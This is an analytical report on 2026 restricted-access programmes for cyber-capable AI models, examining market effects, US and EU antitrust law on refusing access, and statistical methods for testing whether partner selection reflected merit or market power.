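A partner's head start in ordinary programming therefore lasted about two months, plus the roughly 19 days when the US directive took Fable 5 offline. For penetration testing without blocks it lasted much longer, because outsiders could not apply for that kind of access to Anthropic's restricted models until 6 October, 182 days after the launch.

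Leads of this kind are hard to keep. The institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If public models improved at that rate, a model that could handle tasks twice as long as theirs would lose its lead in under five months.

### Share prices around 7 April

The best available sign of how investors valued the selection is the share prices of the two security vendors among Anthropic's launch partners. On the day of the announcement, CrowdStrike rose 6.2% and Palo Alto Networks nearly 5%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. They had fallen 7% and 6% in one session in late March, after Fortune first reported that the model existed.

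The gains did not last. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that two days later, CrowdStrike closed down 7.5% and Palo Alto Networks 3.9%. Three security companies that were not launch partners also fell: SentinelOne by 5.4%, Cloudflare by 8.6% and Zscaler by 11.4%. The two partners lost 5.7% on average and the other three 8.5%, which could mean that being a partner limited the losses.

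But the comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. It covers five companies on one day, and SentinelOne did better than CrowdStrike. Cloudflare was using Mythos Preview by May and may already have been one of the unnamed members in April. Zscaler's shares may have fallen partly because analysts disagreed about what AI would do to its business. *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge* (Malik, 2026) reports that JPMorgan had named Palo Alto Networks its top cybersecurity pick, which might explain some of the earlier rise. Anthropic also announced two things at once, that its model was very good at finding flaws and that certain companies would get it. The first could hurt every security vendor, while the second helped a few.

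No sound study seems to separate these effects. Economists would normally use an event study, which compares a share's movement with the movement expected from the market as a whole. If the market rose 2% and CrowdStrike usually moved 1.2 times as much as the market, the expected gain would be 2.4%, and only the other 3.8 points of its rise on 7 April could be due to the news. For a useful study, researchers would need to do this for every listed security vendor and know which were secret members. Even then, they would be measuring investors' expectations, not sales. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing doesn't measure commercial effects either.

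### Costs and substitutes

Early partners paid more per token than later ones. Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic considered it at least as good in most cases. A partner that had spent $1 million of its own money on Mythos Preview could have bought the same number of tokens for $400,000 two months later. Anthropic's credits covered much of the token cost, but not the time engineers spent checking and fixing what the model found. Since June, Anthropic has also stored for 30 days everything customers send to these models, which a company with sensitive code may dislike.

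Some partners would also have earned money from a wider release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Its Frontier AI Models to Google Cloud* (2026) cites Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which shows that 47% of its 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Cloud companies usually take a percentage of such sales. Amazon and Google could therefore lose commissions while Anthropic kept customers waiting, so they had less to gain from a long window than CrowdStrike did.

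Substitutes reduce the advantage further. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that refusing a customer hurts that customer only if it has nowhere else to go. When the article appeared in March, the leading developers' models were about equally good at coding. Its argument was weaker for software security in April, when no public model matched Mythos Preview, and stronger again after GPT-5.5 came out.

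### When a single developer refuses a customer

Companies can usually choose their customers. The law firm CMS says in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that because the fines under one US law on frontier AI are modest, developers largely decide for themselves even whether to release a model. A firm that was refused access in the United States and wanted to challenge the decision would therefore have to rely on general antitrust law, mainly the Sherman Act.

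Section 2 of that act forbids a company to monopolise a market. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) explains how this limits a company's freedom to refuse to deal with rivals. The usual case involves a monopolist that controls an important technology and either won't sell it to rivals or sells it to them only on discriminatory terms. In the leading case, Aspen Skiing (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the court treated Aspen Skiing as close to the limit of Section 2 liability.

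Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust protection remains for a company that loses access. Brookings thinks current US law offers little hope to an application developer in that position. Kanter (2026), who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division until the end of 2024, points in *Antitrust for the AI Era* to Viamedia v. Comcast (2020), in which an appeals court rejected Comcast's argument that Trinko had ended such claims.

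To win a competition lawsuit, a firm denied early access would have to prove that the developer had monopoly power and that the refusal harmed competition. Its case would be stronger if the developer had sold to it before and gave up profit by stopping. The hospital-software maker from the earlier example would almost certainly lose, because it does not compete with Anthropic. A company that sells code-scanning tools built on Claude would have a better case, since Anthropic sells its own code scanner.

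Monopoly power would be the hardest part to prove. Brookings cites an estimate that Anthropic had 40% of enterprise spending on AI models at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. US courts rarely find a monopoly when a company has less than about half of a market. The plaintiff could argue for a narrower market, limited to models that can carry out a complete simulated attack, in which Anthropic was briefly the only supplier. But courts look for lasting power, and GPT-5.5 arrived after 16 days.

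Developers have openly denied access to competitors. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, when OpenAI was about to buy it, and in January 2026 it blocked xAI's access. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues that Congress or the states should ban unjust discrimination of this kind, as earlier laws did for railways and telephone companies. Such a ban would probably still let a developer withhold a restricted model from a firm that could not keep it secure, but it would make it harder to refuse a secure firm just because it was a competitor.

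A genuine security reason would usually defeat a section 2 claim, because it is a reason other than harming a rival. The firm bringing the claim would then have to show that the security reason was a pretext. In *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, Lee reports suspicions that Anthropic limited Mythos because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers, while Anthropic says its motive was purely safety. A shortage of computing power is also a lawful reason to limit sales. But if a company gave applicants one reason and its internal records showed another, a court might doubt both.

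### When a group keeps an outsider out

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between companies, even if none of them has a monopoly. In Associated Press v. United States (1945), the Supreme Court considered the rules of a news agency owned by more than 1,200 newspapers. Members could not sell the agency's news to outsiders. A newspaper that did not compete with any member could join easily. But if a member in the same city objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of all members and had to make a large payment, which in New York would have exceeded $1 million.

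The court held these rules illegal even though other news agencies existed. The Associated Press could still limit its membership, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with existing members. Under the same principle, an access programme could reject a security vendor for poor custody of the model, but not because CrowdStrike would lose customers to it.

Later cases made exclusion harder to challenge. In Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985), the court decided that expelling a firm from a buying cooperative was not automatically illegal unless the expelled firm could show that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed.

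Singh argues that Project Glasswing is plainly a joint action and risks being an illegal group refusal to deal. She notes that Google was a partner while OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not, and that nobody outside knew how Anthropic decided what counted as critical infrastructure. The weak point in her argument is that Anthropic apparently chose the members by itself. Members of the Associated Press could vote against admitting a competitor, but there is no public evidence that Apple or CrowdStrike could. A refused firm would have to prove that partners helped exclude it, for example with an email from one of them objecting to its admission.

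Her concern about information sharing is better supported, because the partners did agree to exchange information and, at first, to keep some of it from outsiders. Competitors could use such a channel to discuss prices or product plans, but the risk is low if they discuss only software flaws. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An excluded firm would also have had less to complain about once Anthropic had allowed members to warn others about critical flaws.

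Safety does not excuse every agreement among competitors. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. A group of partners could therefore defend a limit on membership by pointing to the risk of leaks, but not by claiming that security works better with fewer vendors.

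Singh recommends that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department could use the process to limit how long partners keep exclusive access and what they may share. It issued such letters quickly during the pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. A letter doesn't rule out a later case or bind private plaintiffs, but requesting one would make the developer explain its reasons before anyone sued.

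### Selection under EU law

EU competition law has a detailed test for selective distribution, in which a company sells only through chosen dealers. The test comes from a 1977 case in which the German electronics maker SABA had refused to supply the wholesaler Metro. Choosing dealers on quality alone is generally lawful if the product requires it and the manufacturer uses objective criteria, applies them uniformly to all potential dealers and demands no more than necessary. A maker of restricted models could easily argue that its product needs careful handling. Anthropic would have struggled in April to show that it applied criteria uniformly, because it had published none.

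The test covers resellers, not ordinary users, so it applies to only part of an access programme. It could apply to the cloud companies that sell Anthropic's models, or perhaps to the security firms in OpenAI's Daybreak network that use the models for their customers. A limit of 200 places would also go beyond selection on quality. The EU exempts many such limits automatically, but only if the supplier and the buyer each have no more than 30% of their markets. A developer with Anthropic's estimated 40% share would instead have to justify the limit.

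A hospital or software maker that wanted the model for its own use would have to prove that the developer was dominant and had abused its position. This would be somewhat easier in Europe than in the United States, since European courts have occasionally found dominance at a market share of around 40%. In a 2025 case about Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that refusing access to a platform built for outside developers can be an abuse even if the app could survive without it. The platform's owner can defend itself by proving that access would endanger the platform's security. Claude is similarly open to outside developers, but nobody has tested whether the ruling extends to a version that the developer never opened to the public.

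The EU's Digital Markets Act, which bans large platforms from favouring their own products, would suit such complaints better. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI.

### Investors among the partners

In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies' investments gave them rights to a share of revenue and, in some cases, consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the investors technical and business information that others lacked. They did not conclude that the deals were illegal.

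Early access to a restricted model could be another form of that privileged information. A cloud company that was refused access would have to prove more than that an investment existed, since Amazon and Google were strong candidates on criticality alone. It would need a contract term or a conversation that tied access to the investment, and evidence that the arrangement harmed competition and not just one competitor. Security would explain why Amazon got the model, but not why an equally secure cloud company with no stake in Anthropic had to wait. Private firms cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they would have to persuade the FTC to act or bring a Sherman Act case themselves.

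### When officials asked for the restriction

The Sherman Act does not apply to the federal government, so a firm cannot sue officials under it for leaving the firm off a list. The firm can sue the developer, and the outcome would depend partly on whether officials gave an order or made a request. Anthropic could hardly be liable for obeying the licence requirement of 12 June. An informal request gives much less protection. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved the purchases they made to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that this did not make the purchases lawful.

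The government's role in the GPT-5.6 preview fell between a request and an order, because OpenAI agreed to limit the launch but officials then approved each partner. If a rival of one of those partners sued, OpenAI could say it did not make the final choice. The rival would answer that somebody had to propose the names, but it would have to prove that OpenAI left it out for a commercial reason before officials saw the list.

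Foreign companies would have an even harder time. The New Indian Express reports that all the preview partners were based in the United States, although their employees abroad could use the model. OpenAI could say it excluded a French security vendor because the government preferred American partners. Under EU law that would be a complete defence only if the government had left OpenAI no choice, but OpenAI had described its participation as a step it was taking to reach a broader release.

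In any case, rivals could recover little in damages for a thirteen-day window. In the example above, the chosen vendor gains $3.6 million in sales. If ten rivals lose that amount between them and would have kept 20% of it as profit, each loses about $71,000. US law triples damages for private plaintiffs, but even $210,000 would not cover the cost of an antitrust case. Over 242 days, the same calculation gives each rival about $4 million after tripling.

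## How to test whether merit or market power decided

Favouritism would produce a partner list full of large companies, but so would a fair gatekeeper that knew large companies better. Seven tests can help an outsider tell the two apart. The easiest requires only the selection criteria and the decisions, while the hardest requires years of records on how partners behaved. Developers and officials hold most of these data for the 2026 programmes and have published very little of them.

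### What a partner list can show

Suppose that 60% of eligible firms, meaning those that would benefit from a restricted model and could keep it safe, are large. A gatekeeper that chose 20 of them without regard to size would pick 16 or more large firms about 5% of the time. If it chose 150 the same way, it would pick 120 or more large firms about once in seven million tries. An 80% share for large firms could therefore plausibly be due to chance on a list of 20, but not on a list of 150.

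Real favouritism is also hard to detect in a short list. Suppose a gatekeeper's preference raises each place's chance of going to a large firm from 60% to 75%. On a list of 20, a test that flags 16 or more large firms would give a false alarm about 5% of the time, but would catch the preference only about 41% of the time. With 150 places, a test with the same false-alarm rate would catch it about 99% of the time. The GPT-5.6 preview had only about 20 partners, so their names would have been weak evidence even if OpenAI had published them.

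The table shows how often chance alone would produce the two lists. These calculations depend on the share of eligible firms that are large, which outsiders don't know.

| Share of eligible firms that are large | 16 or more large firms in 20 places | 120 or more large firms in 150 places |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | About 1 in 7 million |
| 70% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 63% | 55% |

The list of 150 is strong evidence that market power decided if 60% of eligible firms are large, but it is what a fair gatekeeper would produce if 80% are. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) discusses the same difficulty in studies of lending and policing, where researchers call it the qualified pool or denominator problem.

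An outsider also needs to know who applied, including the firms that were refused, because most of the other tests compare refused firms with admitted ones. If 60% of eligible firms are large but 80% of applicants are, a list that is 80% large suggests that the burden of applying, rather than the gatekeeper's judgments, favoured large firms. A programme that works by invitation has no applicants, so the nearest equivalent is the set of firms the gatekeeper considered, which may be recorded only in its emails.

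Ten of the 11 outside partners Anthropic named in April were listed companies or parts of one, as were all but two of the organisations OpenAI named. If 60% of eligible organisations were listed, random selection would produce counts at least this high about 3% of the time for Anthropic and less than 2% for OpenAI. If 80% were listed, it would do so about a third of the time for each. Even a very low probability would be weak evidence of how access was decided, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose which partners to name. Anthropic named only about a fifth of its April members, and a company announcing a new programme has good reason to mention Apple before a little-known firm.

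### Whether written criteria predict the choice

The easiest test is to check whether the gatekeeper wrote down its criteria before choosing, and whether people who apply them without knowing the results would choose the same firms. Suppose 100 firms apply for 20 places, and two independent scorers rank them using only the written criteria. If 17 of the scorers' top 20 got in, the criteria explain most of the choice, since a random pick of 20 would match only four on average.

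If the three firms that got in without a top score are all large customers of the developer, an outsider should ask why the gatekeeper made exceptions for them. But if 60% of applicants are large customers, three chosen at random would all be large customers about 22% of the time, so the gatekeeper's reasons are better evidence than the count.

Choosing firms that meet the stated criteria is evidence that merit decided only if the criteria are specific and fair. Almost any firm could count as a "trusted organisation", and a gatekeeper that gives points for revenue can follow its own rules while favouring large firms. It also matters when the criteria were written, because a gatekeeper that writes them after choosing can tailor them to the firms it already picked.

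Anthropic said it chose its launch partners because billions of people depend on their infrastructure, and it gave this reason in the announcement that named them. That reason fits Apple and Microsoft well, but it would also fit Oracle and Meta, which Anthropic did not name. Tarre describes OpenAI's access in April as depending on trust, validation and safeguards. These criteria concern the chance of misuse, and would not help a scorer decide whether a bank or a maker of hospital software would prevent more harm.

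The government's choices in June are even harder to check. In The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026), John Coleman, legislative counsel at the free-speech group FIRE, asked of the officials, "What factors are they using?" OpenAI's executives could not say. They told WIRED, in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it.

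That procedure would allow a simple check if OpenAI released the correspondence. Comparing the list it sent with the officials' changes would separate the company's preferences from the officials'. If large customers already dominated the first list, the government could hardly be responsible for their dominance.

Since October, Anthropic has published fairly specific requirements for its Red Team Access tier. For example, a small firm without an accreditation needs two certified testers. Independent scorers could apply most of these rules, so this is the first 2026 programme where the test would work. Running the test would still require the applications Anthropic received and its decisions on them, which are not public.

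### Matched pairs

A matched-pair test compares firms that are alike in merit but differ in market position, like the two makers of hospital software that differ only in whether a conglomerate owns them. The test counts only split pairs, in which one firm gets in and the other doesn't, because size made no visible difference in the rest. If the gatekeeper is neutral, the larger firm should win about half of the split pairs. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs split and the larger firm wins 28 of them. A result at least that favourable to larger firms would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The test needs at least five split pairs to meet the usual 5% threshold, since the larger firm would win five out of five by chance about 3% of the time.

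The hard part is matching the firms, which should face similar harm from attacks, guard the model equally well and gain equally from having it. If a researcher matches only on criticality, the larger firm may legitimately win access because it has more engineers to fix what the model finds. Matching on certificates would be a mistake where they mostly show which firms sell to governments and large companies.

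A researcher can test the effect of money by pairing large and small customers who have been with the gatekeeper equally long. To test the effect of familiarity, the researcher would pair firms of equal size and spending, only one of which the gatekeeper has dealt with before. If the large firms' advantage disappears when both firms in each pair are equally well known to the gatekeeper, favouritism is an unlikely explanation.

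Comparing two developers' decisions about the same firm avoids much of the need to match similar firms. A cloud company is equally critical whether OpenAI or Anthropic is considering it, so if each developer admits its own suppliers and passes over the other's, criticality cannot be the reason.

The April lists give a mixed result. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, are on Anthropic's list but not OpenAI's. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI, is on OpenAI's list but not among the partners Anthropic named. Commercial ties would produce this pattern, but Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, is only on Anthropic's list. The developers also named organisations for different reasons. OpenAI listed supporters of a wider programme, some of which may not have had its restricted model. Four companies are also far too few to support a conclusion.

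This comparison would also not detect favouritism towards large firms if Anthropic and OpenAI favoured them equally. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) points out the same limit in an earlier method of this kind, which compares the decisions of police officers of different races and can detect only differences between the decision makers.

### Regression and its two traps

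A regression can use every applicant, not just those with a close match. The researcher estimates an equation such as

log-odds of admission = a + b × merit + c × market position

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of admission divided by the chance of refusal. If c is zero, two firms of equal merit have the same chance whatever their market position. If c is well above zero, market position helps. The answer depends heavily on what the researcher puts into "merit".

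Leaving out criticality exaggerates bias. In this invented example, 1,000 firms apply and the gatekeeper looks only at whether they are critical.

| | Large firms admitted | Small firms admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 60 of 150 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Not critical | 3 of 150 (2%) | 13 of 650 (2%) |
| All | 63 of 300 (21%) | 33 of 700 (5%) |

Large firms get in more than four times as often, but only because more of them are critical. If a regression left out criticality, the whole gap would show up as an effect of size. This is omitted-variable bias, and it is hard to avoid because the gatekeeper usually knows things the researcher does not, such as how an applicant handled an earlier flaw report.

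Controlling for a credential that doesn't reflect merit can hide bias toward large firms. Suppose 100 large and 100 small firms have equal merit, but 80 of the large firms and only 20 of the small ones hold an expensive certificate. The gatekeeper admits half of the certified firms in each group and nobody else, so 40 large firms and 10 small ones get in. Large firms get four times as many places with the same merit. But a regression that controls for the certificate finds no effect of size, because large and small certified firms had the same 50% chance.

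*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) explains this second trap with the US Supreme Court case Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The power company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees although it had little to do with the work. Controlling for diplomas would have made the racial gap look smaller, even though the diploma rule caused the unfairness. In an access programme, controlling for revenue or market share could likewise hide an advantage for large firms. The 2025 framework for choosing defenders lists both as signs of criticality, so a researcher who controlled for its measure of criticality would be controlling partly for size.

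Jung and colleagues propose a three-step remedy. The researcher uses all the available information to estimate how good the decision would have been in each case, compares the groups while controlling only for that estimate, and then calculates how strong an unseen factor would have to be to overturn the result. They tried it on 2.2 million police stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. The excess in searches of Black and Hispanic people was substantially larger when they controlled only for the estimated chance that a person was carrying a weapon than in an ordinary regression with every available control.

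For early access, the researcher would estimate in the first step how much harm each firm would prevent with the model. The researcher could include size in that estimate, but only as far as size predicts harm prevented. The estimate would then leave out the certificate in the example, because certified firms did no better than the others.

Nobody can observe what a refused firm would have done with the model, so the estimate has to come from admitted firms. If the gatekeeper admits unknown firms only when it has exceptionally good evidence about them, the admitted ones will be better than the refused ones in ways the researcher can't see. The estimates for refused unknown firms will then be too high, and the gatekeeper will look more biased than it is.

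Nobody can run this regression on the 2026 programmes from public data, because the partner lists include only organisations that were admitted. By a common rule of thumb, a regression with five explanatory variables needs about 50 admissions and 50 refusals. Anthropic's June expansion admitted enough organisations, about 150, but the GPT-5.6 preview did not.

### Comparing results, and why averages mislead

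The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing results instead of admission rates. If a bank's loans to Black borrowers are repaid more often than its loans to white borrowers, the bank has probably demanded more of Black applicants. For early access, the equivalent result is the harm each firm prevented with the model. If small partners prevented much more than large ones, the gatekeeper probably held the small ones to a higher standard. This outcome test does not require the researcher to know everything the gatekeeper knew about the applicants.

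Averages can lead to the wrong conclusion, however. In the earlier familiarity model, merit averages 0 across all applicants, known and unknown firms are equally good, and the gatekeeper admits every firm whose estimated merit is above 1. The table adds three variations on that case.

| Bar for known firms | Bar for unknown firms | Known firms admitted | Unknown firms admitted | Average merit of admitted known firms | Average merit of admitted unknown firms |
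|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13.2% | 1.3% | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 18.6% | 1.3% | 1.29 | 1.16 |
| 0.63 | 1 | 24.1% | 1.3% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| −1 | −1 | 87% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

When the gatekeeper applies one bar to everyone, the admitted known firms average 1.45 and the admitted unknown firms 1.16. It treats both groups alike, but a researcher who compared these averages would conclude that it favoured unknown firms. The averages differ because the gatekeeper knows enough about known firms to recognise the outstanding ones, so some of its estimates are far above 1. It knows so little about unknown firms that its estimates stay close to average, and nearly all the unknown firms it admits are only just over the bar.

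In the second row, the gatekeeper favours known firms by lowering their bar to 0.8, but the averages still make it seem to favour unknown ones. The averages would be equal, and the gatekeeper would seem neutral, only if it lowered the bar for known firms to about 0.63 and admitted 24% of them.

A researcher can compare the last firm admitted from each group, because that firm shows where the bar is for its group. In the first row, the last known firm and the last unknown firm both have an estimated merit of 1. In the second row, the estimates are 0.8 and 1, which shows that the gatekeeper favoured known firms. One firm's results are too noisy to rely on, so the researcher would average the results of all the firms in each group that barely got in. To find them, the researcher needs the gatekeeper's ranking or some other sign of who was close to refusal.

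Gaebler and Goel propose a test for bias that does not require finding the borderline cases. It indicates bias against a group only if the group has both a lower admission rate and better average results. They prove that the test is always right if one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily with the decision maker's estimate of merit. They found that this condition held approximately in lending, law-school admissions, bail and police searches. When they applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches.

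The condition fails when one group is much harder to judge than the other, as is the case with known and unknown firms. In the first two rows of the table, known firms have both a higher admission rate and better results, so the combined test does not indicate bias. That is correct in the first row but misses the favouritism in the second. The error is worse in the last row, where the gatekeeper refuses only firms with an estimate below −1. Known firms there have a lower admission rate and better results, so the test would indicate bias against them although the bar is the same for everyone. The test is therefore unsuitable for a programme that admits most applicants after a light check, unless the gatekeeper has about the same amount of information on each applicant.

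Simoiu and colleagues show that admission rates and results, even together, may not show which group faced a lower bar. In their example, police search 71% of one group of drivers and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures fit a threshold of suspicion of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second. They fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well, if innocent and guilty drivers in the second group are easier to tell apart. Simoiu and colleagues instead estimate the thresholds directly, using 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. Their method relies on comparing many departments, but only two or three gatekeepers choose the users of restricted models.

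Even perfect knowledge of the last firms admitted can mislead if the gatekeeper has other legitimate aims. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2022) proves this for bail judges and other gatekeepers, and shows that it can happen even when those aims are unrelated to the group a case belongs to.

Suppose a gatekeeper requires $30 million of benefit from every firm. It counts the harm a firm would prevent, plus $10 million if the firm would be a useful site for testing the model, as half of all large firms and half of all small firms would be. Firms that just qualify either prevent $30 million of harm and are not useful test sites, or prevent $20 million and are. If both kinds are equally common among large firms, the large firms that just qualify prevent $25 million on average. If the second kind is three times as common as the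 first among small firms, the small firms that just qualify prevent $22.5 million on average. A researcher who measured only harm prevented would conclude that the gatekeeper favoured small firms, although it applied the same rule to all.

The finding would still be useful if the gatekeeper was supposed to consider only harm. According to *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, tests of this kind can reject the claim that a decision maker ranks people by an accurate prediction of the outcome it is mandated to pursue. In the example, the test would correctly show that the gatekeeper was not ranking firms only by the harm prevented. A researcher can reach that conclusion only if the gatekeeper has stated its goal.

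The results of the 2026 programmes are too incomplete for any version of the outcome test. Anthropic's October figures come from only 33 organisations, which classified their findings differently, and Mosk's estimate covers only large members. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported in April that most companies with access to Mythos Preview or OpenAI's model were using it on their own internal systems, where outsiders will never see what it found. Counting flaws would also favour firms with more code. A fair comparison would need to measure the harm each firm's fixes prevented and estimate what the firm would have found without the model.

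Project Glasswing, however, produced a group of borderline firms. Its roughly 150 June members got in only when the programme grew, so they were probably closer to the cutoff than the first 50. Comparing the results of large and small organisations within the June group would be more informative than comparing averages for the whole programme. Some June members may have been organisations Anthropic had not thought of earlier, so the group isn't a perfect substitute for a ranking.

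### Firms just above and below a cut-off

If the gatekeeper scores applicants and admits those above a fixed score, a researcher can compare firms just above and just below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 70, firms with 69 and 71 points are nearly equal in merit, so any difference in their results is mostly due to the rule.

This comparison shows whether the gatekeeper applied the cut-off to every firm. Suppose the cut-off is 70, and 30 large and 30 small firms score between 65 and 69. None of them should get in. If the gatekeeper admits 12 of the large firms and one of the small ones, it is making exceptions for size. If the 13 exceptions were random, large firms would get at least 12 of them only about once in 2,000 times. The researcher should also check whether scores bunch just above the cut-off. If 25 large firms score from 70 to 72 and only five score from 67 to 69, reviewers may have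 raised the scores of firms they wanted to admit.

The same comparison can measure what access is worth. If firms just above the cut-off gain customers much faster than firms just below it, early access is probably the reason. That would be better evidence than the share prices of five security companies, which also reflected other news.

A cut-off test can't show whether the score is fair, because a gatekeeper that gives 20 points for revenue and then follows its scores exactly would pass. The result also applies only near the cut-off, so it is weak evidence about a tiny supplier with 30 points.

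None of the 2026 programmes has published scores. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's estimate that, for most of its June partners, an attack could affect 100 million people. An auditor could ask which partners fall below that figure and check whether Anthropic admitted them because their failure could kill people or because they were good customers.

### Test applications

In an experiment, the researcher creates the comparison by sending the gatekeeper pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's size or connections, then recording which get in. Because nothing else differs, unseen merit can't explain a gap in acceptance rates over many pairs.

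The gatekeeper could run the experiment itself with real applications. It would send one copy of each application to reviewers with the firm's name, revenue and parent company, and another copy without them to different reviewers. If large firms' applications score higher with those details and small firms' don't, the details are influencing the reviewers. This would be better than inventing firms, which would deceive people who guard a dangerous model, and identity checks would stop most of the invented firms' applications anyway. Real firms could volunteer instead, but no two are exactly alike.

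The sample size is manageable for a large programme. If reviewers approve 60% of one kind of application and 40% of the other, a researcher needs about 95 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Using two copies of the same application reduces that number, because the differences between firms cancel out.

A preference for known names would not prove favouritism, because a reviewer may reasonably trust a company that has handled flaw reports well for years. To check, the gatekeeper could add the same verified security test results to both copies. If the gap closes, reviewers were using the name as a substitute for that kind of information. If it remains, they probably care about the name itself.

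Test applications miss everything that happens outside the application form. They could not have shown why Anthropic invited Apple or how two months of lobbying influenced a later invitation. They would suit OpenAI's partner form and Anthropic's current tiers, which take applications. Anthropic has target decision times for its two lower tiers and lets a refused organisation reapply after seven days. A firm could therefore reapply with only one change, such as an added reference from a famous client, although reviewers who remembered the first application might not judge the second independently.

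Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, designs a similar experiment for the period after admission. A tester sends identical requests through a developer's own product and through the interface it sells to other companies, in the same hour, and repeats this for months. Differences in speed, errors or limits can reveal that the developer gives its own product better service. A variation could compare two admitted partners, because a small firm gains little from access to a restricted model if the developer serves large customers first when chips are scarce.

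### Whether established partners lose access after failures

A gatekeeper also has to decide what to do when a partner leaks findings, lets an unauthorised person use the model or leaves flaws unfixed. If small partners lose access after such failures and large ones get a warning, market power is probably protecting the large ones. Removal is a better test of favouritism than admission because the gatekeeper has by then supervised every partner for a while. At admission, it could plausibly have favoured large partners just because it knew them better.

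Failures are rare, though. If 5% of 200 partners have a serious failure each year, the researcher has ten cases a year. Suppose five are large firms and five are small. If the gatekeeper removes all five small firms and none of the large ones, chance would produce that result only once in 252 times. If it removes four small firms and two large ones, chance would produce a gap at least that big in the same direction about a quarter of the time. In the first few years, the researcher could therefore detect only blatant favouritism.

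A gatekeeper might also have a good reason to be lenient with a large firm. Removing the maker of an operating system could delay fixes for a billion machines, while removing a small consultancy might harm few people. The researcher should therefore also look at lighter penalties. A gatekeeper can make a large partner reduce its number of users or submit to an outside inspection without cutting off its fixes, so imposing no penalty is much harder to justify. Gatekeepers may also be slow to remove anyone, because a removal shows publicly that they chose badly.

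No public report describes an organisation losing early access in 2026 because of its own failure. The unauthorised users in the April leak were not partners. In October, Anthropic moved existing members into Specialized Access without new approval, and so passed up a chance to check which of them still met its standard.

The events of June came closer to a usable test. On 12 June the US directive took Mythos 5 away from every organisation that had it, and on 26 June officials let more than 100 US institutions use it again. Anthropic therefore has a complete list of the organisations that lost access. A researcher with that list and the annex to the Commerce Department's letter could compare the American organisations that regained access on 26 June with those that did not. If the two groups were equally critical and secure but the first was much larger or better connected, officials or Anthropic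 would need to explain why. The comparison would have to leave out foreign organisations, because the government excluded them for their nationality. Neither Anthropic nor the department has published its list.

### The published analysis of Project Glasswing

Besanson's working paper, from April 2026, appears to be the only published attempt to apply a formal test of this kind to one of the programmes. It models a developer that sells access to its AI models and also competes with some of its customers. Such a developer can profit by keeping its best model from rivals, and Besanson uses two measures of how strong that temptation is:

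tier gap = (restricted model's score − public model's score) / restricted model's score

exclusivity = share of paying customers without access to the restricted model

The gain from shutting out rivals grows with the tier gap or with exclusivity, as long as the other is above zero. Besanson puts the tier gap between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's best public model, at 0.25 to 0.40 for cybersecurity, and exclusivity at 0.95. Their product is about 0.24 to 0.38, above the 0.2 threshold for scrutiny in his framework.

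The estimate of exclusivity is rough because it includes about 12 partners but not the more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic admitted in April. But the paper reports that Anthropic had over 300,000 business customers, so more than 99.9% of them lacked access whether or not those organisations are included. Using that figure would raise the product slightly and leave the conclusion unchanged.

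Under the framework, a developer can justify the restriction as a safety measure if it publishes its reason, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and both publishes and regularly reviews the technical conditions for a wider release. Besanson judged that Anthropic met all three conditions in April because it had published its purpose, included competitors in the partner group, and committed to a broad release once it had adequate safeguards.

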